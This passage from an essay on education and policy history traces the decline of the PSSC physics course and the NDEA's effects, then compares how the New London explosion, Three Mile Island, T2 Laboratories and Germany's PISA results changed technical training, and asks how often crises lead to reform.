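French's explanation of PSSC's own decline begins with practical problems. Teachers had to rent the films, which might not arrive in the week they were needed. The films also came to look dated, and teenagers laughed at the physicists' haircuts. Laboratories needed space and equipment, while a textbook was cheap and teachers could follow it step by step. Schools gradually went back to relying on the book, and later editions of PSSC's own textbook partly returned to the traditional order of topics.

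French emphasizes the teachers most. PSSC students were supposed to ask open questions and treat scientific knowledge as provisional, which is hard to handle for a teacher who is unsure of the physics. The committee understood this from the start. It wrote a teacher's guide much bulkier than the textbook and ran training institutes that brought many hundreds of teachers together with people who had created the course. But the country had about 15,000 physics teachers, and many of them, through no fault of their own, lacked the background to teach the course.

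Many of the teachers who took to PSSC said thirty years later that it had changed their professional lives, but schools had trouble replacing them. By 1986, French wrote, almost no young physics teachers were entering the profession. A team of excellent physicists could write a course in a few years, but schools need newly prepared teachers every year. Zacharias had said in 1961 that lasting improvement would take substantial and continuing investment in people, time and money, but the large initial investment did not continue at that level.

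French wondered whether reformers might do harm by moving teachers from a course they teach well to one they feel inadequate to teach. The physicist Arnold Arons had firmly rejected that objection in 1960, and French did not treat it as a reason to stop trying. But if the worry is right, the results from PSSC's first enthusiastic schools would overstate what the course could do in an average school.

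Other parts of the reform survived in less visible ways. French noticed that rival physics textbooks had picked up pieces of PSSC's approach. The American Physical Society's *Development of K-12 Instructional Materials at the National Science Foundation* describes a bigger change in elementary schools. Almost no elementary science textbooks included hands-on activities before the projects of this period, and almost all did afterwards. The society is praising work that physicists led, but its claim can be checked against old textbooks. The change may have lasted because publishers could copy activities into ordinary textbooks without needing a new kind of teacher.

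The new courses contained little technology, even though they were a response to a satellite. Their developers thought that applications dated too quickly for a textbook and left them to individual teachers. Zacharias seems to have had second thoughts. In January 1986, a few months before he died, he suggested to French that teaching physics through a car's engine and tail light might be a better way to reach younger or less academic students.

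### The fight over "Man: A Course of Study"

The curriculum projects also lost political support, and *Man: A Course of Study*, for children of about ten, did more damage than any other course. In the 1960s the organisation that had grown out of PSSC used it to try its method on social studies. The psychologist Jerome Bruner led the design, and the NSF paid for the course. Pupils explored what is human about human beings by studying salmon, herring gulls and baboons, and then the Netsilik Inuit of northern Canada.

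The course included films of Netsilik families hunting and butchering animals. It also taught that they had sometimes left old people or newborn girls to die when food was short. The designers wanted children to see how a very different society made sense to the people living in it. Some parents thought their ten-year-olds were learning that no moral rule was better than any other.

After protests in several school districts, the dispute reached Congress in 1975. Representative John Conlan, an Arizona Republican, proposed requiring the NSF to get congressional approval before promoting new course materials. The House narrowly rejected this, but it also narrowly passed an amendment from Robert Bauman, a Maryland Republican, that would have let Congress block individual NSF grants, including research grants. The final bill left out Bauman's amendment. By then the NSF had stopped funding the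 course and was reviewing the rest of its curriculum work.

This was the old fear of federal control of schools again. The 1958 act's ban on directing curricula did not apply to the NSF's courses, because it covered only the act's own programmes and the NSF paid for its courses under separate authority. The physics courses had caused little trouble, but the new biology courses had drawn protests over evolution. In 1958 a congressman who attacked federal science courses risked looking careless about national defence, but by 1975 relations with the Soviet Union had eased and Conlan did not face that risk.

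Federal curriculum reform ended for reasons that went beyond this fight. The NSF's spending on education had been shrinking relative to its spending on research since the 1960s. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration nearly eliminated the NSF's education programmes, acting on a wider belief that schools were a matter for the states. The dispute probably made those cuts easier, since it left the curriculum projects with fewer defenders. The cuts did not last, and by 1986 French could welcome a "revived" science education directorate.

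### The physicist bubble

Supporters of the 1958 act also wanted more scientists and engineers, and the case for training them relied heavily on the claim that the Soviet Union was producing "two to three times" as many graduates a year. American newspapers had reported from 1954 that the Soviet Union was training far more technical specialists, and the specific ratio soon followed. In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) traces the ratio to Nicholas DeWitt's research on Soviet education.

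DeWitt had given many warnings about the ratio. Soviet and American degrees were not equivalent, and standards at some Soviet institutions were doubtful. Above all, the totals included a great many correspondence students, who posted their homework to overworked instructors and never entered a laboratory. DeWitt also added a long appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of the statistics. Alexander Korol, who wrote a similar study at MIT, refused to print the two countries' enrolments side by side.

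Officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission repeated the ratio in speeches and testimony without mentioning any of this. Physicists did the same after the launch. Hans Bethe used it in radio talks, although his notes suggest he did not know where it came from.

Even setting the warnings aside, people misread the ratio. Kaiser found that it held only for degrees in engineering, agriculture and health combined, with science and mathematics left out. Counting engineering, science and mathematics instead shrank the Soviet advantage to a tenth of its size. In physics, which people usually called the most important field, the United States was producing about twice as many graduates as the Soviet Union. Anyone could have worked this out from DeWitt's published tables.

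There were doubts about the shortage at home too. *STEM Education and Workforce Policy* (Salzman, 2023) cites a 1957 study in which the economists David Blank and George Stigler found no evidence of a shortage of scientists in the country. The NSF was also sceptical and worried that crash programmes would flood the universities with students. Physics may have been an exception. Kaiser reports that throughout the 1950s and into the mid-1960s, more employers than job seekers registered with the American Institute of Physics' placement service. But much of that demand depended on government spending on defence and space, so budget cuts could remove it.

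Physics was already growing quickly before Sputnik. Between 1945 and 1951, the number of new doctorates doubled every 1.7 years. The best evidence that Sputnik added to this growth is a comparison with Britain and Canada, which had similar universities, had worked with the Americans on the atomic bomb, and had also trained many more physicists after the war. In the decade after the launch, British physics doctorates grew only as fast as British doctorates in general, and Canadian ones grew more slowly than that. In the United States and the Soviet Union, which were competing in space, physics kept growing faster than other fields. This comparison does not show how much of the American growth came from the education act and how much came from the much larger sums that Washington was spending on research.

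Kaiser's estimate of the act's share is probably too high. He counts 7,000 graduate fellowships in the first four years, or about 1,750 a year. American universities had been awarding about 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, so he concludes that the act raised the country's capacity to fund such students by 70% overnight. But the fellowships were open to students in every field, and the original statute provided for only 5,500 over those years. The act may have mattered more through its preference for new and expanding graduate programmes. The number of American institutions awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970.

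The job market for physicists declined before the universities changed course. By 1968, nearly four job seekers were registering with the institute's placement service for every position. In 1971, 1,053 job seekers registered for 53 jobs. These figures cover physicists who looked for work through the profession's own meetings, so they do not mean that 95% of young physicists were unemployed. Many presumably found other kinds of work, but most of the jobs they had spent years preparing for were gone.

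Physics doctorates peaked that year and had fallen by 47% by 1980, while doctorates in all fields fell by 8%. Kaiser lists several causes that came close together. Defence Department auditors questioned whether the military was getting enough from the university research it paid for. Protesters against the Vietnam War targeted physics laboratories. The government withdrew science students' draft deferments. Then better relations with the Soviets and a stagnating economy led to deep cuts in defence and education budgets.

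Economists usually explain such swings with the "cobweb" model. A shortage raises wages, high wages attract students, and the students graduate years later into a glut, which drives the next group away. Kaiser thinks physics looked more like a speculative bubble, in which excitement feeds on itself. Newspapers and officials exaggerated the Soviet lead, physicists used Sputnik to amplify the claim, and the resulting money drew in more students, which seemed to confirm that the field was booming. He favors this explanation partly because cobweb models have a poor forecasting record. In 2000, a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government, concluded that nobody had accurately forecast supply and demand for scientists with doctorates.

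The exaggeration clearly happened, but the delay in training seems at least as important. Even if every official had quoted DeWitt correctly, a student who began a doctorate in 1964 still could not have known what the Pentagon would pay for in 1970. History doctorates also fell by 39% from their peak, although nobody had been warning Congress about a shortage of historians, so some of the bust in physics must have come from the end of a general expansion of universities.

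Whether this counts as failure depends on what the training was for. American universities awarded 24,000 physics doctorates between 1945 and 1975. If the aim was a large reserve of technically able people for a long contest with the Soviet Union, the training achieved it. Much of the harm from the overshoot fell on young physicists who had planned careers around research jobs that no longer existed. The bust did little to discredit claims that the country was short of scientists and engineers. Salzman follows these claims through later decades, up to President Obama's talk of a new "Sputnik moment", and finds that careful reviews of the data repeatedly failed to support them.

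### What the 1958 act can take credit for

In 2005 the White House science office asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, what the National Defense Education Act had achieved. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) studied four of the act's ten titles: the student loans, the school equipment grants, the graduate fellowships, and the testing and guidance programme. They concluded that these programmes had "contributed to general upward trends" while in force. They also credited the act with helping students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college.

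This conclusion probably had to be modest, because almost every trend in American higher education was rising. By Kaiser's figures, the share of Americans in their early twenties who earned a bachelor's degree doubled between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Families were getting richer and states were building colleges. In 1964 the baby boom reached campuses and raised first-year enrolment by 37% in a single year. The act contributed to this growth, but it is unclear whether it accounted for 2% of it or 20%. To find out, researchers would need to compare students or colleges that received the money with similar ones that did not.

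Salzman reports that 166 colleges publicly protested the act's loyalty affidavit and that 32 refused all funds under the act until Congress repealed the affidavit in 1962. Comparing those 32 with colleges that took the money would be an imperfect way to measure the act's effect, because colleges that could afford to refuse federal money were probably not typical. Studies that convincingly isolate that effect, by any method, are hard to find.

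Rose (2016), in *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment*, argues that federal student aid under the 1958 act and the Higher Education Act of 1965 was an important earlier cause of the steep rise in women's degrees, which many people trace to feminism and to Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. If Rose is right, one of the 1958 act's biggest effects was one its sponsors hardly mentioned when they promoted it as a defence measure. The argument is plausible because women could borrow under the act on the same terms as men, whereas the G.I. Bill had mostly helped men, since few women had served in the war. But the 1965 law followed only seven years later and also offered aid to students, so it is difficult to say how much of the rise the 1958 act caused.

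The National Defense Education Act outlasted the alarm over Sputnik, and Congress kept renewing its programmes after the first four years. The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) covers graduate fellows from as late as 1973, by which time the physics job market had collapsed. Congress later moved the act's language centres into the Higher Education Act and was still funding them in the early 2020s.

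The student loans continued under a series of names, finally as Perkins loans, until 2017. They lasted partly because each college ran its own loan fund and could lend the money again as former students repaid it. Campuses across the country therefore had an office with a reason to defend the programme and new students every year who needed it. The PSSC course, by contrast, often depended on a single physics teacher in each school.

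## How have other shocks changed technical training?

After Sputnik, Congress paid for new courses and fellowships, but no school had to teach the PSSC physics course and no university had to train more physicists. Other reformers have been able to compel change, because a state can refuse to license an engineer and an accrediting body can refuse to approve a degree. Governments and professions used such powers, or money, after a school explosion in Texas, a nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, a chemical explosion in Florida and poor test results in Germany.

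### New London and the engineer's licence

On 18 March 1937 natural gas exploded in the basement of a school in New London, in the East Texas oilfield. According to NOAA (2015), a US science agency, 500 students and 40 teachers were in the building, and almost 300 of them died. School officials had recently approved tapping into a nearby company's line of residue gas, a common way to save money in the oilfield. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed it building up.

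The 1937 Texas school explosion led to two state laws. One required companies to add strong-smelling sulphur compounds to natural gas so that people would notice leaks. The other required anyone practising as an engineer to hold a licence from a new state board. The governor signed the licensing law on 28 May, ten weeks after the explosion. *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an archive catalogue entry on SNAC, reports that the public pressed for the law because people believed poor engineering was partly to blame. *The Texas Engineering License* (2013), from Lessons of the 1937 Texas School Explosion, quotes the official account that legislators passed it as emergency legislation because the public could not tell who was qualified.

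The proposal to license engineers in Texas predated the explosion. The Texas Society of Professional Engineers' *TSPE 90th Celebration* recounts that the society formed in 1936 and was soon campaigning for a licensing bill. *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States* (Luna, 2020) reports that 40 states already licensed some or all engineers by 1937. Wyoming was the first, in 1907, because people with no engineering background were filing mining applications. The only other state Luna names where a disaster prompted the law is California, where a dam failure killed an estimated 400 people in 1928. Legislators elsewhere sometimes discussed such bills for more than four years. Nearly all the remaining states had passed licensing laws by about 1950, so the explosion probably brought the Texas law forward by a few years, and by little more than a decade at most.

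The law had little effect on training for decades. According to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, the state judged applicants on their education and experience and required no examination until 1992. In 1965 the legislature also exempted employees of private industry, mainly because industry wanted it to. From September 1992, new engineers needed a degree from an approved curriculum and had to pass two examinations. The state made this change because Texas engineers were having trouble getting licences in other states, which had stricter rules, and not because of anything to do with gas or schools.

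Exemptions like the 1965 one are normal in American engineering. *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market* (Hur, Kleiner and Wang, 2018) describes a bargain in which professional associations pushed for licensing and employers accepted it as long as they could use unlicensed staff for most tasks. In 2012 about 31% of civil engineers held a licence, compared with only 9% of electrical engineers. The paper found that licensing had small effects on the labour market. Good evidence that it made engineering safer is hard to find, and many states' rules left out natural gas work, even though gas caused the New London explosion. After gas explosions in Massachusetts in 2018, federal investigators recommended that a licensed engineer approve all natural gas projects. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports that 31 states had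 exempted these projects.

### Three Mile Island and the nuclear industry's inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing cooling water. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators, misled by their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow to a trickle. By the time anyone understood the problem, the core was beyond repair, but little radiation escaped.

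President Carter appointed a commission to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. According to an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kemeny's commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. It sharply criticized operator training, and faulted both the industry and the NRC for neglecting the human side of running a reactor.

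The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, and control room operators already had to pass written and oral examinations before the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training*. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling, though without serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the advice did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

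The US Navy also had a working model for better training. It had run reactors since the 1950s under Admiral Hyman Rickover's strict system of instruction and inspection. When the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident, they chose Eugene Wilkinson, the first captain of the first nuclear submarine, to lead it.

The nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, reports in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* that the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. In 1985 it formed the National Academy for Nuclear Training, which reviews and accredits every utility's training for the key jobs at a plant. The Kemeny Commission had wanted a government agency to accredit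 the institutions that trained operators, but the industry created its own accreditor.

American utilities had less to lose than most businesses from letting other companies inspect their plants, because in 1979 most had local monopolies and hardly competed for customers. They also shared the danger that, after another bad accident, the public might want every reactor closed, including the well-run ones. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO, called the companies "hostages of each other". INPO kept its reports from the public but announced plants' ratings at meetings of chief executives, which embarrassed those at the bottom. The industry's mutual insurer also charged lower premiums to plants with good ratings.

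Embarrassment did not always bring change. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. Then in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty, and ordered the plant to shut down. Executives found INPO's ratings harder to ignore when they knew the regulator could close a plant.

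The government was slower to require better training. After the accident it had utilities review their own training and staff qualifications. An NRC panel later judged that these reviews could achieve only limited results, because each utility decided whether it was doing well enough. The supporting research covered routine operations common to many plants but left each utility to work out what its staff should do when something went wrong, a serious omission after Three Mile Island. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to set training requirements. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that relied on INPO's accreditation, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that this was not enough. The NRC published the binding rule on 26 April 1993, fourteen years after the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, often a critic of the industry, calls the process slow and cumbersome but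 thinks it made plants safer.

Plant performance improved. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Training probably deserves some of the credit, since operators' mistakes cause shutdowns, but there are other explanations. In the early 1980s the NRC was making utilities take reactors offline to install new equipment, which lowered output at the start of the period. Utilities also learned to refuel faster. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and larger specialist companies bought many of the reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that competition and consolidation were associated with a 10% gain in operating efficiency.

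Competition came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s. INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the NRC's, because every American nuclear utility joined INPO, which left no plants without it for comparison. Output is also an indirect measure of safety, since a plant can run smoothly for years with staff who would handle a rare emergency badly.

### T2 Laboratories and the chemical engineering degree

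T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a fuel additive in a single large reactor. On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the cooling failed. As the mixture overheated, the sodium in it began to react with the solvent, and the reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the two owners, and injured 32.

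CSB's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), from the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found that the company's owners had probably not known this violent reaction could happen. One of them, a chemist, had tested the recipe in a one-litre glass reactor at temperatures up to 380°F. When the investigators repeated the recipe in sealed test cells, the violent reaction began above 390°F. Three of the first ten full-size batches got unexpectedly hot, but the company adjusted the recipe slightly each time and continued. It later made the batches a third larger, apparently without a new hazard analysis.

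Both owners had relevant bachelor's degrees and experience in the chemical industry, though not with reactive processes. The one who died was a chemical engineer and was active on the board that advised his old university on its chemical engineering curriculum. The CSB concluded that his ignorance of reactive hazards was fairly typical of the profession, because most American degrees did not specifically teach students to recognise them. It cited a 2006 survey of 180 chemical engineering departments, in which only 11% required a course in process safety, the study of how to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases in chemical plants.

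Teaching material already existed. A committee of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers had been supplying universities with safety lessons since 1992, including two on runaway reactions. There had also been many earlier accidents. In 2002 the CSB counted 167 serious reactive incidents in the United States between 1980 and mid-2001, with 108 deaths, and asked two federal agencies to extend their safety rules to more reactive chemicals. Neither agency had fully done so by 2009. The CSB had also investigated four other runaway reactions in which companies failed to recognise the hazard.

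T2 may have had more effect on degrees because its owners had the right qualifications and still missed the danger. The remedy was also easier to adopt because no legislature had to agree. In September 2009 the CSB asked the institute to work with ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees, to add reactive hazards to the degree requirements. According to the CSB, ABET approved a broader change in October 2011, covering all chemical process hazards, and the new criteria took effect in 2012. ABET accreditation is officially voluntary, but a department that lost it would have trouble attracting students.

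Ford, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education*, bring together surveys of what departments taught:

| Year | Departments replying | Share requiring a process safety course |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

The first row comes from the same survey as the CSB's 11%. The CSB seems to have divided by all 180 departments that received the survey, while Ford and colleagues divide by the 102 that replied. Both percentages represent about 20 departments with a required course. By 2023 the number had roughly doubled to about 42, though the 2023 survey also included Canada.

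ABET's change probably explains part of this. The share rose by six points in the six years before the new criteria took effect and by ten points in the two years after. But different departments answered each time, and with about a hundred respondents, a ten-point rise could partly be chance. More than half of the 2023 respondents taught process safety themselves, and departments with such an instructor are more likely to have a course.

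The share of chemical reaction courses covering reactivity hazards also rose, from 25% in 2010 to 68% in 2020. This looks like the clearest success, since it is what the T2 owners lacked. However, 74% of departments in the 2010 survey said they covered "safety and runaway reactions", so some of the increase may come from how the surveys described the topic.

ABET did not require a separate safety course, and in 2023 nearly half of the departments taught safety only within other courses. Those departments expected students to learn less about it than departments with a required course did. Teachers complained that the degree was already full, and one said their department was being asked to cut about 15 credits. Others had never worked in industry and relied on guest speakers. Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the survey paper and the leading textbook, thought the complaints about finding staff had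 not changed since 1990, even though there were now far more teaching materials.

None of these surveys measured whether graduates prevent accidents. That would be hard to measure because serious accidents are rare at any one plant and many working engineers graduated before 2012.

### Germany's PISA shock

PISA is an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The first results, in December 2001, put Germany below the OECD average in all three subjects and showed an unusually large gap between children from richer and poorer homes. Many Germans had believed their school system was one of the world's better ones, and the news stayed on front pages for weeks, although nobody had been hurt and the schools had not suddenly changed.

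Germany had also done poorly in an international mathematics and science test in 1995, but the public reacted much less. Several of the later reforms were already under discussion, and some states had introduced them. *The PISA Shock, Socioeconomic Inequality, and School Reforms in Germany* (Davoli and Entorf, 2018) cites the education researcher Florian Waldow, who argues that national standards, central examinations, all-day schools and changes to lower secondary schools were all under way before the PISA results came out. Waldow argues that politicians used PISA to win support for these reforms. According to Population Europe, PISA changed some people's minds and gave others a justification for what they already thought.

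Germany's 16 states run their own schools, so no national minister could order a reform. In 2003 and 2004 the states' education ministers agreed on common standards for what pupils should be able to do at certain ages, and they founded an institute to test whether pupils met them. National tests against the standards began in 2009, and by 2012 the standards covered every type of school. Most states also introduced a common school-leaving examination between 2005 and 2008. Enforcement was milder than in Britain or the United States. The institute publishes results for states, but individual schools receive only a private summary.

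The federal government acted mainly through funding. Most German children went to school only in the morning, and Tes' *Germans swallow their pride* reports that the government offered the states four billion euros to develop all-day schooling. OECD's *Germany's PISA Shock* reports that federal spending on education nearly doubled in the early 2000s, though this was a smaller change than it sounds because the states pay for most German schooling.

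Germany's average reading score rose from 484 in 2000 to 509 in 2015, a quarter of a standard deviation, and by then Germany was above the OECD average in all three subjects. Davoli and Entorf also found that the score gap between children of highly and poorly educated parents shrank from more than 70 points in 2009 to less than 40 in 2015.

*After the Shock* (2017), by the American education research group NCEE, presents Germany's improved scores as a direct result of the reforms, which it says took the country to "the top of the international rankings" in a few years. This overstates both the improvement and the reforms' role in it. Germany was comfortably above average but well behind the leaders, and some of the reforms the report lists came too late to have raised the scores. For example, the right to childcare from the age of one began in 2013, and a child who was one that year will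 not reach 15, the age at which students are tested, until about 2027. Even a child who started kindergarten at three in 2005 was only about 13 at the time of the 2015 test.

The earliest gains are hard to attribute to the standards, because scores were already rising between 2003 and 2006, when the standards were new and there were no national tests of them. Teachers may have changed how they taught as soon as they heard the results, or pupils may have become more used to this kind of test. Davoli and Entorf list seven reforms that researchers and practitioners think contributed, but they do not estimate the effect of each one. The states adopted central examinations, longer school days and mixed-ability schools at different times, so a careful comparison between states would be better evidence than the national trend.

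The improvement did not last. By 2022 the reading average had dropped to 480, slightly below its 2000 level, and mathematics was at 475, the lowest German result in any PISA round until then. The pandemic had closed schools, and more pupils were new to German. Scores fell in many other countries too. So the fall does not show that the reforms failed, but if events outside the schools can lower scores that much, they may also have helped raise them earlier.

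### Which lever reached the classroom?

The comparison is easier with the dates side by side.

| Shock | Main lever | First formal change | When it reached training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New London, 1937 | State licence | 10 weeks | 55 years, when Texas required an approved degree and examinations |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Industry accreditation, with pressure from the insurer and regulator | 9 months | About 6 years, when the training academy opened |
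| T2 Laboratories, 2007 | Accreditation of degrees | Nearly 4 years | 5 to 9 years, as departments adapted and the first full classes graduated |
| PISA, 2001 | Agreed standards and federal money | About 2 years | 7 to 10 years, as testing began and spread |

The last column is approximate because reforms reach classrooms gradually. INPO was inspecting plants well before 1985, and some chemical engineering departments had taught process safety for decades.

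Texas responded fastest, but its 1937 engineering licensing law changed training the least. A licence controls who may do certain work, so it affects education only if applicants must learn something new to get one. The Texas law mostly recognised engineers for the education and experience they already had, and later exemptions meant many never needed a licence. The operators at Three Mile Island had passed licensing examinations, but these had not prepared them for the accident.

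Accreditation, which acts on the institution that does the teaching, was the most dependable of these levers. Licensing strengthened it. Once Texas required an approved degree for a license, graduates of an engineering school that lost approval would have found it harder to qualify. But a department can comply by adding a few lectures. The relevant ABET criteria take up a few words in a long list of requirements, and a university has little reason to do more than they require.

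Nuclear operators' training changed more deeply than chemical engineering degrees did, because of conditions that would be hard to reproduce. The utilities ran the training themselves and would bear much of the cost of an accident, whereas a chemistry professor faces no comparable penalty if a former student causes an explosion. There were only a few dozen utilities, so INPO could visit every plant repeatedly and talk to every chief executive. The insurer and the NRC gave those executives further reasons to pay attention.

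Insurance mattered only in the nuclear case, and only alongside INPO's inspections, because an insurer needs some way to tell good training from bad. Funding worked best when it bought things schools lacked, such as extra hours in the day, but it is less clear that it improved the teaching. The main national study of Germany's all-day schools found little evidence that attending one was enough to raise test scores.

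In every case, much as with Sputnik, somebody had prepared at least part of the reform before the shock. But chemical engineering departments had good teaching materials available free or cheaply for fifteen years before T2, and most did not require a course that used them. Having these materials ready saved time when departments needed lessons after 2011, but finding people to teach them was harder. INPO and the utilities could hire Navy veterans who had spent years running reactors, while many chemical engineering departments are still looking for someone who has worked in a plant.

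## How often do crises lead to reform?

Some reform followed every shock described so far, which is largely why historians still write about them. These cases can show how a shock leads to reform, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often that happens.

Suppose researchers record 100 shocks. Ten lead to a major reform, and two other major reforms happen without any shock. A historian looking back at the twelve reforms would find that ten of them, or 83%, followed a shock. But someone living through a shock should expect only a 10% chance of major reform. Both figures are correct, but people often cite the first kind of figure as if it were the chance of reform after the next disaster.

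Neither figure shows whether shocks cause reform, because that depends on how often reform comes in similar periods without a shock, and a list of famous cases leaves those periods out. If two of 20 quiet periods brought reform, the rate is 10%, the same as after a shock, and the shocks made no difference. If it was two of 1,000, the rate is 0.2%, and a shock made reform fifty times as likely, even though most shocks still led to none.

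Lists of cases also rarely fix in advance how soon a reform must follow a crisis to count, which is another weakness. In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes mention China's economic opening in 1978 against the background of the Cultural Revolution, which had ended two years earlier, and the Great Leap Forward, which had ended about sixteen years earlier. With a window that long, almost any reform in almost any country follows some crisis. Their examples also include Nazism in Germany, so the change that follows a crisis need not be an improvement.

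### Disasters and disaster policy

In *After Disaster*, Birkland found no evidence that the disasters that affect the most people put the most pressure on politicians, according to Reda's *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*. Pressure for measures to limit future damage was much stronger after earthquakes than after hurricanes, though the two can do equal damage. Scientists were already working on earthquakes before they struck. No comparable group was pressing for change on hurricanes, so Congress mostly paid for the clean-up.

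Even when a disaster leads to a law, officials may behave as before. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* lists 15 federal laws on natural hazards between 1950 and 2004, roughly one every four years. For most of that time, the laws dealt mainly with relief and much less with mitigation, which means reducing damage in advance through measures such as building codes and limits on where people build. A 1988 law let the federal government give states mitigation money worth 10% of what it gave them for repairs. From then until mid-1996, mitigation spending under this programme was less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief.

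States could get the mitigation money only after a disaster, although experts agreed that mitigation should come first. Congress responded to the Midwest floods of 1993 by raising the share from 10% to 15%, but it kept that condition. It did not create a national fund for work before disasters until 2000. The following year the Bush administration closed Project Impact, a four-year-old programme that helped communities prepare, as ineffective. The programme was so new that its supporters had little firm evidence to defend it. Birkland concluded that the idea of mitigation had entered the law without changing what officials did, because quick and generous relief won politicians more support.

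The number of successes also depends on how long after each crisis researchers look for new laws. Congress passed the main earthquake act in 1977, partly in response to the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. A researcher who looked only at the two years after the earthquake would have counted it as a failure.

A list of laws does not show how many disasters led to no reform. The best attempt to find out is *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021). It uses scores from the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster risk, under which governments rated their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. The paper compares the average scores of 85 countries in 2007–2011 with those in 2011–2015, and tests whether countries that had unusually bad disasters in the earlier period improved more. "Unusually bad" meant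 worse than the country's own long-term average in the number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses.

The countries with worse disasters did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, even after allowing for income, type of disaster and starting score. Chile and Japan are both rich countries. Chile's losses were more than five times its long-term average, and its score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain in the sample. Japan's losses were more than three times its average, but its score did not change, even though its disasters included the 2011 tsunami and the nuclear accident at Fukushima.

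About 74% of the countries reported some improvement between the two periods. So a writer who looked for better policy after almost any disaster in those years would probably have found it, and might have credited the disaster.

This result does not prove that disasters have no effect. Governments scored themselves, and officials who have just seen their emergency services fail may give lower scores even while they are fixing the problem. Japan's score did not change even though it replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, which was a large reform. The disaster database also includes events that killed as few as ten people or affected as few as a hundred. Australia's total of 21 disaster deaths was nearly three times its usual number, by the paper's count. The study is therefore good evidence that a bad run of floods and storms does not reliably improve policy, but weaker evidence about rare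 catastrophes.

### Economic crises

Economists have tested the link between crises and reform for longer, using a model called the war of attrition. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, set it out as follows. A country has an unsustainable deficit, and everyone would gain from ending it. But two groups disagree about who should pay, and whichever gives in will bear more than half the cost. Each group can block a settlement, and knows how much delay is hurting it but not how much delay is hurting the other. A group keeps waiting as long as

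*cost of waiting a little longer < chance that the other side gives in during that time × gain from winning rather than losing*

Suppose winning is worth $10 billion more than losing, and the other side has a 5% chance of giving in each month. Waiting another month is then worth $500 million. A group that loses $300 million a month from inflation will hold out, but it will settle if a crisis raises its losses to $700 million. A crisis can therefore leave the country better off overall, if it ends the delay soon enough.

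The model also allows reform without a crisis. As months pass and neither side gives in, each learns that the other is tougher than it had hoped, until one decides that waiting is no longer worth it. Reform might therefore come in a month when an outside observer sees nothing else change.

The evidence is fairly good for the crises the model describes best. Easterly and Drazen (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, found that countries did better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, and that the same was true of the black-market premium, the gap between the official and street prices of foreign currency. They did not find this pattern for large budget deficits, large current account deficits or shrinking economies.

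Alesina and colleagues did find an effect for deficits, in data on rich and developing countries from 1960 to 2003. They defined a deficit crisis as a year with a deficit of at least 4.75% of GDP, the worst quarter of the sample. A crisis was associated with a deficit cut the following year of 1.5 percentage points of GDP in countries without a directly elected president and 3.4 points in countries with one. After four years the cuts were 4.0 and 5.3 points, so the main difference seems to be that presidential governments acted sooner. Governments whose party controlled the legislature also made larger cuts.

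However, the study uses the deficit to measure both the crisis and the reform. A country picked because its deficit is unusually large this year will tend to have a smaller one next year even if its government does nothing, for example because a recession ends and tax revenue recovers. Some of the apparent reform must be this return towards the average. The difference between kinds of government is harder to explain this way, although it could arise if deficits fluctuate more in countries with presidential systems.

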